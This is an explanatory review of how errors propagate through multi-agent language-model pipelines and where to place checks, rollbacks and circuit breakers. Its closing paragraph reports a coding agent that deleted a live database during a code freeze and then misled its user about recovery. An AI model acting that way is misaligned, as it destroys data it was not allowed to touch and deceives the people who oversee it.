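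Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Earlier mistakes can't explain a lower chance of getting the first 24 steps right, because a run fails at its first mistake. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long task as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, and its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. The new prompt had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning, so either change, or both, could have helped.

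## Errors passed between specialised agents

A model that works alone can reread what it has done, but when developers split a task among specialised agents, each agent usually sees only part of the earlier work. In a common arrangement, a planner breaks down the task or proposes a first answer, an executor carries out the work, and a critic reviews the result.

### What a handoff leaves out

Suppose three such agents split the work of answering the question about a company's revenue per employee. The planner finds $3.6 billion in a press release and $4.2 billion in the annual report. It picks $3.6 billion, which it rates as 60% likely to be last year's figure. It then sends the executor two numbers: $3.6 billion in revenue and 12,000 employees.

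The executor now has the two numbers it needs for the division, but not the source of the revenue figure, the planner's confidence or the alternative the planner rejected. It sends the critic both numbers and the result, $300,000. The critic repeats the division, gets the same answer and approves it.

If the critic had known the figure's source, it could have opened the press release. With the 60% confidence estimate, it would also have known which number most needed checking. The rejected alternative would have helped most, because it was the right answer. All three details would have fit in one extra line: "from the press release, 60% sure, annual report gives $4.2 billion".

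A format check wouldn't catch the mistake, because both revenue figures are present, positive and in dollars. *MASLab* (2025) sorted the failures of AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task, running on a small Qwen model. On a mathematics test, 57% of the failures were format errors, which a program can detect, and 43% were wrong answers in the correct format. On a graduate science test, about four in five were wrong answers. A stronger model would probably make fewer format errors, so a larger share of its failures would pass the check. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that faulty runs often finish without an error signal.

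Many handoffs are in ordinary prose, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the meaning of a message can drift over several exchanges with no obvious error in any of them. For example, "revenue appears to be $3.6 billion" might become "revenue is about $3.6 billion" and then "revenue was $3.6 billion".

### How often later agents repair an answer

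Barrak's study of three-model chains also tracked each answer from one model to the next. It tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions, with 263 from exams (AGIEval), 127 on programming (PythonIO) and 283 on logic (LogiQA). The "planner" simply gave the first answer. The executor saw that answer before giving its own, and the critic saw both.

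The table shows how often each model was wrong as planner, with its error rate when working alone in brackets.

| Model | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% (8%) | 1% (1%) | 15% (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% (42%) | 4% (46%) | 22% (20%) |
| GPT-4o | 40% (56%) | 11% (31%) | 29% (33%) |

In the main result of Barrak's study, three copies of Claude scored 61% on the programming questions when they passed on only a letter, and 98% with a structured handoff. Barrak attributes the gain to the handoff. But in the structured version, Claude was already right 96% of the time as planner, before any handoff, compared with 54% when working alone. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something else in that version, such as its prompts.

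An agent repairs an answer when it replaces a wrong one with the right one, and harms an answer when it does the reverse. Barrak describes the repair and harm rates as totals for all the experiments, but they appear to be shares of all AGIEval answers, including those that needed no repair. The rates correspond to whole numbers of AGIEval questions, and the resulting counts exactly reproduce the final accuracy on that benchmark. The counts across the eight arrangements, 2,104 runs in total, are as follows.

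| Role | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers harmed | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Each role corrected about 27% of the wrong answers it received and made at most 1% of the right ones wrong. The share of wrong answers fell from 18% to 11% along the chain, but most of the planner's mistakes remained after two reviews.

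The models' individual repair rates are harder to compare, because Gemini had fewer errors to correct. It always followed Claude or another copy of itself, while Claude sometimes followed GPT-4o. As executor, Claude repaired 10% of all answers and Gemini 1.3%, which Barrak takes as a sign that Gemini is a weak corrector. If each planner erred equally often in all its arrangements, Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received and Gemini about one in seven. Claude's repair rate was then three or four times Gemini's, instead of eight times.

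Barrak also concludes that most final errors originate with the planner. The counts support this. The study attributes each final error to the earliest unrepaired mistake, and by that rule at least 198 of the 228 began with the planner. However, because the planner answers first, this rule also counts against it any question that all three models would have missed, and replacing the planner would not have fixed those errors.

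The chains gained little over the best single model. Gemini alone scored 92.4% on AGIEval, and three copies of it in a structured chain scored 93.5%. Structured chains cost about two to three times as much as simple single-model runs.

### Do errors grow or shrink?

Multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, but a written report can contain dozens of claims. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) followed individual claims through 500 chains of two or three models, on ten topics including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and all earlier responses, then wrote a new version.

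A program split each response into single factual claims. It scored each claim between 0 (well supported) and 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language-model judge. The response's hallucination score H is the average over its claims. The study measures propagation in two ways:

relative change at step i = (Hᵢ − Hᵢ₋₁) / Hᵢ₋₁

amplification = H of the last response / H of the first response

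An amplification below 1 means errors shrank. It averaged 0.84 in chains of two and 0.64 in chains of three, where the score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

Factual accuracy, which the study measured separately, also fell slightly in the chains of three, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Both measures can fall together partly because an agent can improve its score by deleting claims. If 4 of 10 claims are unsupported and the next agent deletes two of those, the unsupported share falls from 40% to 25% without any claim being corrected. If the agent also deletes or distorts a few true claims, the answer becomes less informative.

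Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive responses to see what became of them:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error preserved | 21.3% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

So correction was much more common than amplification, but about one error in five passed through a handoff intact.

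The main experiment can't separate the effect of a model's position from the effect of the model itself. Its averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third, and Llama may score better on this measure wherever it goes. In a smaller comparison of all six orders, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, so position probably accounts for a little over half of the fall from 0.42 to 0.27.

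The best order depends on the measure. Chains that ended with Llama had the lowest hallucination scores (0.26 and 0.27), while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest factual accuracy (about 79%). The ranking of the six orders on one measure was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on the other.

In both studies, later agents had a good chance to recover from earlier errors, because each could see the original question and nothing irreversible had happened. A critic that receives only a summary would have fewer chances to repair an error.

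### With and without a coordinator

The way agents are connected also affects how errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In chain workflows the error advanced one step at a time. In denser networks, an agent may hear the same error from several others. If each mention has an independent chance q of persuading it, then

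P(agent adopts the error after k mentions) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.3, the chance is 30% after one mention and 66% after three.

A coordinator can interrupt this spread by comparing the agents' work before combining it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model in which n agents handle separate subtasks, each wrong with probability p, and one surviving error ruins the result. If a coordinator detects each error with probability d and corrects what it detects,

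P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

A pipeline of four agents that each err 5% of the time fails 19% of the time without a coordinator (d = 0). A coordinator that catches three in four errors reduces the failure rate to 5%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of coordination on real tasks. The study covers 260 configurations of model, team design and benchmark, including 180 on the four benchmarks with full cost data. All the designs had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In the independent design, agents worked in parallel and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigned the work and cross-checked it. In the decentralised design, agents debated each other. The hybrid design combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents.

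The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in the run logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed even twice as often. The table compares the estimates with the failure rates implied by the study's average results.

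| Design | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that amplification did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The independent agents never passed work to each other, so the 17.2 figure does not measure how errors travel down a chain.

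Evidence still suggests that a coordinator helps with particular errors. The rate of errors from forgotten context was 24.1% with independent agents and 8.3% with a coordinator, and the rate of contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Misunderstandings between agents were more common in the hybrid design, at a rate of 12.4%, than in the centralised design, at 1.8%.

The task affected performance more than the team's design did. On financial analysis, where agents could research filings and news separately, a centralised team scored 81% higher than a single agent. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, every team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The teams assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the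 inventory. The extra handoffs used up the budget without adding information.

Differences between designs can be hard to detect when all the agents have the same information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five designs on 100 questions from a prediction market, using the same Claude model and tools throughout. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two designs remained statistically significant.

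### What kinds of failure occur

To prevent errors from spreading, developers need to know where they start. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely analysed 150 records of agent teams at work and derived a widely used classification of 14 types of failure. They then had a language model label a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams. According to Buteau in *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, the model agreed with human labels 94% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

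*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups into which the 14 types fall:

- System design: an agent violates its task or role instructions, or the system lacks a clear rule for stopping.
- Misalignment between agents: an agent restarts the conversation, wanders off the task or ignores what another agent told it.
- Verification: nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete or wrong.

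The planner in the revenue example withheld information, a failure in the second group, and the critic's approval was a failure in the third. A single bad answer can therefore involve several types of failure, and counting the types doesn't show which one caused the others.

The frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks (Meiklejohn, 2026, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe these as failure rates in production, but they come from coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks set by the researchers. They also cite 79% as the share of failures due to specification and coordination. That share should be treated as approximate, because the percentages have changed between versions of the classification (*Maat*, 2026).

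Some of these faults are also common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to runs of its own agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved a faulty output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

The classification also assumes that the agents belong to one system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of the original types, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur there. Others become ambiguous, since an agent that withholds information from another may be serving its own user faithfully.

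### The first mistake and the decisive one

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than naming the type of failure, because the first wrong step may have done no harm. Suppose the planner writes down 11,000 employees, but the executor looks up the number again and uses the correct 12,000. The planner then picks the wrong revenue figure, which neither agent corrects, and this second mistake causes the failure.

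*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a success, assuming that earlier steps stay the same and later ones adjust to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

This definition works less well when a run contains two independent mistakes. If the planner gets the revenue wrong and the executor later gets the employee count wrong, correcting the revenue leads to a correct result only if the executor gets the count right on the rerun. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, chance may determine whether the revenue error counts as decisive.

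Zhang and colleagues used the definition to build a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Giving it one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it flagged worked best for finding the step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. When given the whole log, the model did worse than random guessing at finding the step in short runs (about 13% against 19%). In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

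Newer models have done better on a different benchmark, *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 693 runs, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. Annotators traced each error to the step that introduced it, rather than to later steps that repeated it. They agreed on the responsible step 78% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right step in 41.1% of cases, the best result among 13 models that each read the whole run at once. GPT-5 scored 32.7% when it read the whole run at once and 42.7% when it read one step at a time, which used more than three times as many tokens. Random guessing scored 8.7%. Errors in using tools were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them. A wrong argument in a tool call can look normal, like the wrong customer number in the refund example.

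The two benchmarks don't measure progress directly. The runs in AgentHallu averaged only 7.6 steps, which makes the search easier, but Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models fully agreed, leaving harder cases. Neither benchmark's published results include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

These results are also a reason for some caution about the earlier evidence from Wang and colleagues, who used a language model to mark where fatal faults enter a run. If such models often pick the wrong step, those faults could enter earlier or later than the study suggests.

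Automated attribution can still be useful when developers look at many failures together. For the only hand-built team in Who&When, all three methods Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not which step of a particular run to undo.

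## Where to place checkpoints

Developers also try to catch errors during a run, because the faulty step is hard to find after the run has failed. A checkpoint is a point in a pipeline where a person or program examines an output before later steps may use it. Its catch rate is the probability that it detects an error that is present.

Checking every stage can be slow and expensive. *Sherlock* (2025), which presents a system for deciding where in a workflow to put checks, reports that a single verifier made a task take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Most pipelines therefore have room for only a few checks, and the designer has to decide where to put them. An early check finds errors while they are easy to see and fix, but it misses any that later stages introduce. Checking later covers more stages, though by then some errors are hidden in calculations and prose.

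### One check in a four-stage pipeline

Suppose a pipeline has four stages and a budget for one check. The check catches 80% of the errors from the stage just before it, and its catch rate falls by 15 percentage points for each further stage of delay. At the end of the pipeline, it catches 80% of stage 4's errors but only 35% of stage 1's. If stage j errs with probability eⱼ, a check after stage k catches on average

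expected errors caught = Σ eⱼ × [0.8 − 0.15 × (k − j)], over stages j = 1 to k

The best position depends on which stages make the errors.

| Position of the check | Every stage errs 5% of the time | Stage 1 errs 20%, the others 2% |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| After stage 2 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| After stage 3 | 0.098 | 0.129 |
| After stage 4 | 0.115 | 0.109 |

When all four stages are equally reliable, the best place for a checkpoint is the end, because a check there covers four sources of error, while one at the first handoff covers only one. When most errors come from stage 1, the ranking of positions reverses. If the other three stages have equal error rates, the end stays best until stage 1's error rate is about 3.3 times theirs. As that ratio rises, the best position moves toward the start one handoff at a time, reaching the first handoff at a ratio of about 5.3.

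In Barrak's chains of three models, most final errors began with the planner, which is a reason to check early. An early check is also worth more than the table shows if a wrong figure makes later stages err more often, because the example doesn't count the further mistakes the check prevents.

With two checks and equal error rates, the best positions depend on whether the second check has an independent chance of catching errors the first one missed. If it does, checks after stages 3 and 4 catch the most, 0.162 errors per run. But checks by similar models may tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, an error that escapes one check also escapes any check with a lower catch rate. Checks after stages 2 and 4 are then best, catching 0.145 errors per run, because repeating a check on the same material adds little.

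### Repair costs and irreversible actions

The position that catches the most errors may not save the most money. Suppose running each stage costs 1 unit, and fixing an error means rerunning every stage from the one that made it up to the check. An error that nobody catches costs L units. With equal error rates of 5%, the expected savings per run, before the cost of the check itself, are

check after stage 3: 0.0975L − 0.18

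check after stage 4: 0.115L − 0.25

The end check saves more whenever L is above 4, the cost of running the whole pipeline once. So if all the stages are cheap, repair costs are rarely a reason to move a check earlier.

One expensive stage can change this. If stage 4 is an overnight simulation that costs 20 units, and an uncaught error costs 30, the end check saves about 1.0 unit per run. A check just before the simulation saves about 2.7 units, although it catches fewer errors. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that uses language models to build optimisation models, also runs its checks before the refinement and coding steps, so those steps waste less work on a faulty design.

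Irreversible actions matter even more. Suppose stage 3 issues a refund and stage 4 writes the confirmation. A check at the end might detect that the wrong customer got the money, but too late to prevent the payment. It can prevent only errors in the confirmation, so its expected benefit falls from 0.115 errors prevented per run to 0.04.

A better design splits stage 3 in two, so that the agent first proposes a refund and a separate program then pays it. A check between the two covers the first three stages and prevents 0.098 errors per run. In the earlier case of Maria Santos, a program could at this point have compared the account with the delivery address in her message.

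A check on a payment must be able to stop it, whatever the agent concludes. In *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with a separate verifier at each level of a task, the agent can't continue past a rejection. If a level reaches its limit on rejections, the system declines to answer and reports which level failed, so a developer knows where to start looking.

### Inspection on production lines

Factory managers faced the same problem long before developers of AI pipelines did. A part passes through a series of machines, any of which may damage it, and the manager must decide where to inspect it. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, treated both the location of inspection points and the amount of inspection at each as choices. They showed that the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap is at an extreme point of the set of possible plans,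 which leaves far fewer plans to compare.

*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* shows that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* shows a similar result for production networks that don't form a single line, given a certain cost structure.

Suppose a perfect inspection costs 1 unit per item and an undetected defect costs 30. If 5% of items are defective, each inspection prevents an average loss of 1.5 units, so inspecting every item is cheapest. At a 2% defect rate, the average loss prevented falls to 0.6 units, and inspecting none is cheapest. Inspecting half the items is never the cheapest choice unless the cost of an inspection equals the average loss it prevents.

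This suggests that checking a random 10% of an AI pipeline's runs is a poor way to stop errors, though it can still be a good way to learn how often each stage errs, which the calculation above assumes is known. If the pipeline can identify which of its outputs are doubtful, it can check all of those and skip the rest. Reflect-and-correct did something similar by acquiring labels only for suspect items.

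The number of possible checkpoint plans grows quickly with the number of stages, and twenty stages allow more than a million. If every check is perfect, no error gets past it, so the cost between one checkpoint and the next depends only on the stages between them. A program can then calculate the cost of each possible stretch between checkpoints, a little over 200 for twenty stages, and find the cheapest route from start to finish. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* takes this approach, while limiting the available inspection effort and distinguishing between repairable and unrepairable defects.

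Imperfect checks complicate the calculation because the errors they miss carry over into the next stretch of the pipeline. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* covers this case. The best policy at a stage is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but there are exceptions. Raz published a survey of such models in 1986.

The factory models are more useful for their method than for their specific answers, because the shortest-route models assume that defects at different stages are independent and occur at known rates. In a pipeline of language models, one error can cause the next, and the developer has to measure the rates first.

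### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder an error is to find as it moves down a pipeline. Their pipeline wrote financial reports in four stages. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, and an analyst computed changes and ratios from them. A writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, which a reviewer checked for internal consistency. The reviewer could not see the filings, so a wrong figure could pass review, as in the revenue example.

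For the experiment, a program planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checkers then examined the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to any sources. The other was a program that compared the numbers with reference answers and with the researcher's original output.

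| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline in detection came when the analyst turned figures into ratios and the writer turned those ratios into prose. The reviewer made few changes, so detection hardly changed at the last stage.

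Neither checker found 82 of the errors in the final text, and Singh and Pawar describe these as having survived undetected. But the writer may have left some of them out of it. In a later experiment with different models, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained at the end of an unchecked run.

The decline is also gentler than in the four-stage example above. If GPT-4o's catch rates applied to errors from every stage, stage 1 would have to err about nine times as often as each of the others for the first handoff to be the best place for a single check.

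Singh and Pawar also gave the researcher's output to four other models. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, but it applies only to checkers without sources. However well a model reasons, it has no basis for rejecting a plausible revenue figure unless it can look the figure up in the filing.

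### How much did timing matter?

In the study's main experiment, all four agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Singh and Pawar compared a pipeline without checks, one with a number-matching check at the end, and one with the same check at each of the three handoffs. The handoff checks flagged incorrect figures and instructed the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
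|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a developer verifies at all. However, the end check could only report errors, and no later agent could correct them. The first two columns therefore describe the same writing process run twice, and the 2.3-point difference between their survival rates is presumably due to chance. The comparison combines the benefit of fixing errors with the benefit of finding them early.

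A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction. In the detection experiment, the number-matching program had the reference answers and found 67.1% of the errors in the last stage's output. An end check that found the same share and fixed them all would leave at most 32.9%. The advantage of checking at every handoff would then shrink from 42 percentage points to at most 17. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models and the handoff checks did not fix everything they found.

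The checks flagged 75.4% of all planted errors at the first handoff, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. Singh and Pawar measured the later checks with the earlier ones already running, so many of the errors were already gone when the later checks ran. The last figure therefore doesn't show that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of the prose, as Singh and Pawar conclude.

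| Handoff | Errors still present | Errors flagged | Flagged as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

By this estimate, the check at the second handoff found almost as large a share of the remaining errors as the check at the first. The third found a smaller share, but still over two in five.

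All three checks flagged 76.9% of the errors, barely more than the first check alone. Singh and Pawar therefore rate the first check above the other two combined. But 70.2% of the errors were still in the analyst's output after the first check. The second check mostly flagged errors that the first had flagged and the analyst had kept. The share still present then fell to 24.6%, but part of that drop would have happened without the second check, since the unchecked pipeline also lost many errors at this point. Measuring how much the second and third checks contributed would require a run with only the first.

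The study's formula for survival has the same weakness. It multiplies the three shares that escaped:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Multiplication would give the right rate if each check had an independent chance of catching every error, but the later checks mostly found the same errors again. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the agents had rounded or reformatted.

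Only one of the checks' 266 interventions was a false alarm. In 87 of them, the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. These gaps may explain the 0.51-point drop in the consistency score, but part of the drop may be chance, because the two pipelines without corrections differed by 0.28 points even though they worked the same way.

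All the planted errors entered at stage 1, which gives an early check its greatest advantage. The experiment shows that checking figures before other agents build on them can remove most such errors, provided the checker has the right answers and can pass them on. It doesn't show where to put a single check in a pipeline whose later stages also make mistakes.

### Checking every step

If checks take little enough time and compute, a developer can check continually instead of choosing where to place checkpoints. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes SeqCV, a system that does this. Many agent workflows divide a task into subtasks and assume that each result is reliable enough for the next agent to use. SeqCV instead runs the subtasks in order and gives each one all the results that have already passed a check.

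SeqCV checks the text after every short stretch and keeps the stretch only if several different language models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the stretch, splits the subtask into smaller parts and tries again. In the revenue example, SeqCV would check "revenue was $3.6 billion" before any agent divided that figure by the number of employees.

Yao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30% over existing agent systems, though a typical gain would be smaller. They also found that SeqCV did more useful work in a given time than systems that run subtasks in parallel, because it did not have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. The main risk of SeqCV is that different models may agree on the same mistake.

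In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues used voting at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position.

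For each move, the program collected answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), then

P(winning answer is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With k = 2, this is the same as the formula for a herd of loan reviewers who break ties by following their own signals. The reviewers were limited to a lead of two because they could see each other's verdicts. The model calls are separate, so the designer can require a larger lead and get more reliable answers. The table shows the lead needed for at least a 95% chance of completing all the moves without an error.

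| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10.0 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task needs a lead of three for 1,000 steps and four for a million. The total cost of a task with s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × log s.

Voting less often costs more here because fewer answers match. If each call makes m moves before a vote, the cost rises by a factor of roughly 1 / pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, voting every 10 moves costs about 10% more than voting at every move. After allowing for the slightly smaller lead required, voting every 100 moves costs about twice as much, and every 1,000 moves about 17,000 times as much.

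The actual run used GPT-4.1-mini and required a lead of three votes. The program threw away any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Few answers were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average accuracy. The main benefit was that the first two votes on a move were both wrong less often. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

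The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The strategy was in every prompt, so no call had to plan. Each position fitted in a few lines and contained everything the next call needed. Answers could be compared for an exact match, and the model's error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The researchers already knew the right moves, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before choosing k.

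A business report has few of these advantages. Two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, and if the model usually picks the wrong revenue figure, more votes make that figure more likely to win. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same approach to more general tasks. Its method breaks a job into a tree of small actions, runs each action several times and takes a vote, with extra samples when the result is uncertain. This will work best for the parts of a job that have one checkable answer, such as extracting a date or choosing an account number.

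### Rolling back after an error

A check that finds an error is more useful if the pipeline can return to the point before the error. Rerunning everything is the simplest remedy, but it discards correct work and may introduce new mistakes. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026) describes agents that record which steps depend on which, so they can repair the smallest affected part and reuse results that have passed a check. In the revenue example, a wrong revenue figure affects the division and the paragraph about productivity. The agent can keep the employee count, which doesn't depend on revenue.

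Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *COCO*, built a rollback system for teams of agents. It works as follows:

1. Before an agent runs, the system saves its starting state and instructions.
2. After the agent responds, a monitoring model examines the output while the rest of the workflow continues.
3. If the monitor is confident that it has found an error, the system restores the saved state.
4. The agent tries again with its failed answer, a diagnosis of what went wrong and instructions for fixing it.

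With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the agent and a Llama model of the same size as the monitor, the average score on four tests rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. On a test of difficult arithmetic, the average time fell from 15.6 seconds with the original workflow to 15.0 seconds. When Qwen3 monitored itself, the average score was almost the same, but the arithmetic test took an average of 22.7 seconds.

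Showing an agent its failed answer did not always help. On two of the tests, adding this reflection step lowered the average from 69.0% to 68.3% when the agent answered without step-by-step reasoning, and raised it from 71.5% to 72.2% when the agent used step-by-step reasoning. These differences are small, but Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra text containing the error confused the model. That would fit the earlier evidence that models make more mistakes after reading their own.

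Running the monitor alongside the workflow saves time, but until the monitor reports, later agents continue with an output that may be wrong. This is acceptable while they are drafting text, which the system can discard. It is dangerous if one of them can send an email or make a payment, because restoring a saved state resets the agents' records but doesn't recall the email or reverse the payment. A sensible compromise is to run the check in parallel during reversible steps and make the pipeline wait for its result before an irreversible one.

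Late corrections can cause trouble of their own when agents repeatedly adjust a shared estimate. Suppose that in each round the agents subtract the error they measured two rounds earlier. If the estimate starts 1 unit too high and stays there for three rounds, its error then goes

1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3

The agents keep correcting errors that are already gone, and the swings grow. If the agents subtract less than about 62% of the old error each time, the swings die away. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) derives this limit for a mathematical model in which messages from both agents and verifiers arrive two rounds late. Its experiments on factual questions were inconclusive, so we don't yet know whether real debates behave this way. COCO avoids the problem by allowing only one round of correction for each error.

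### Guidance for live systems

Security specialists treat error cascades as a risk in their own right. In December 2025, the security organisation OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, developed with more than 100 experts. Cascading failures are eighth on the list. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* describes these as a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system.

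The fault can be a mistake or an attack. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a public draft of the entry by Henderson and Nagpal, lists hallucinations, malicious inputs, corrupted tools and compromised memory as possible starting points. It contrasts agents with earlier applications, which produced text for a person to review. An agent can act on its output, delegate work to other agents and store the result for later, so an error can spread far before anyone checks it.

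The list reflects expert judgement about which risks matter, but is weaker evidence of how common they are. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), cites real incidents for several of the other risks but none for cascading failures.

*OWASP ASI08*, by the security company PointGuard AI, lists several ways to contain a cascade. One is a circuit breaker between the planner and the executor, which stops passing on work when something looks wrong. For example, it could block all refunds after an agent has issued five in a minute. Others are barriers between parts of the system, access rights that expire when a task ends, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. PointGuard AI sells products of this kind, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the refund example also supports placing a checkpoint where the circuit breaker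 sits, just before the pipeline acts.

Some of these controls limit the damage even when every check misses the error. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes how a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. The announced freeze did not prevent the deletion, but a database that refused the agent's command would have.

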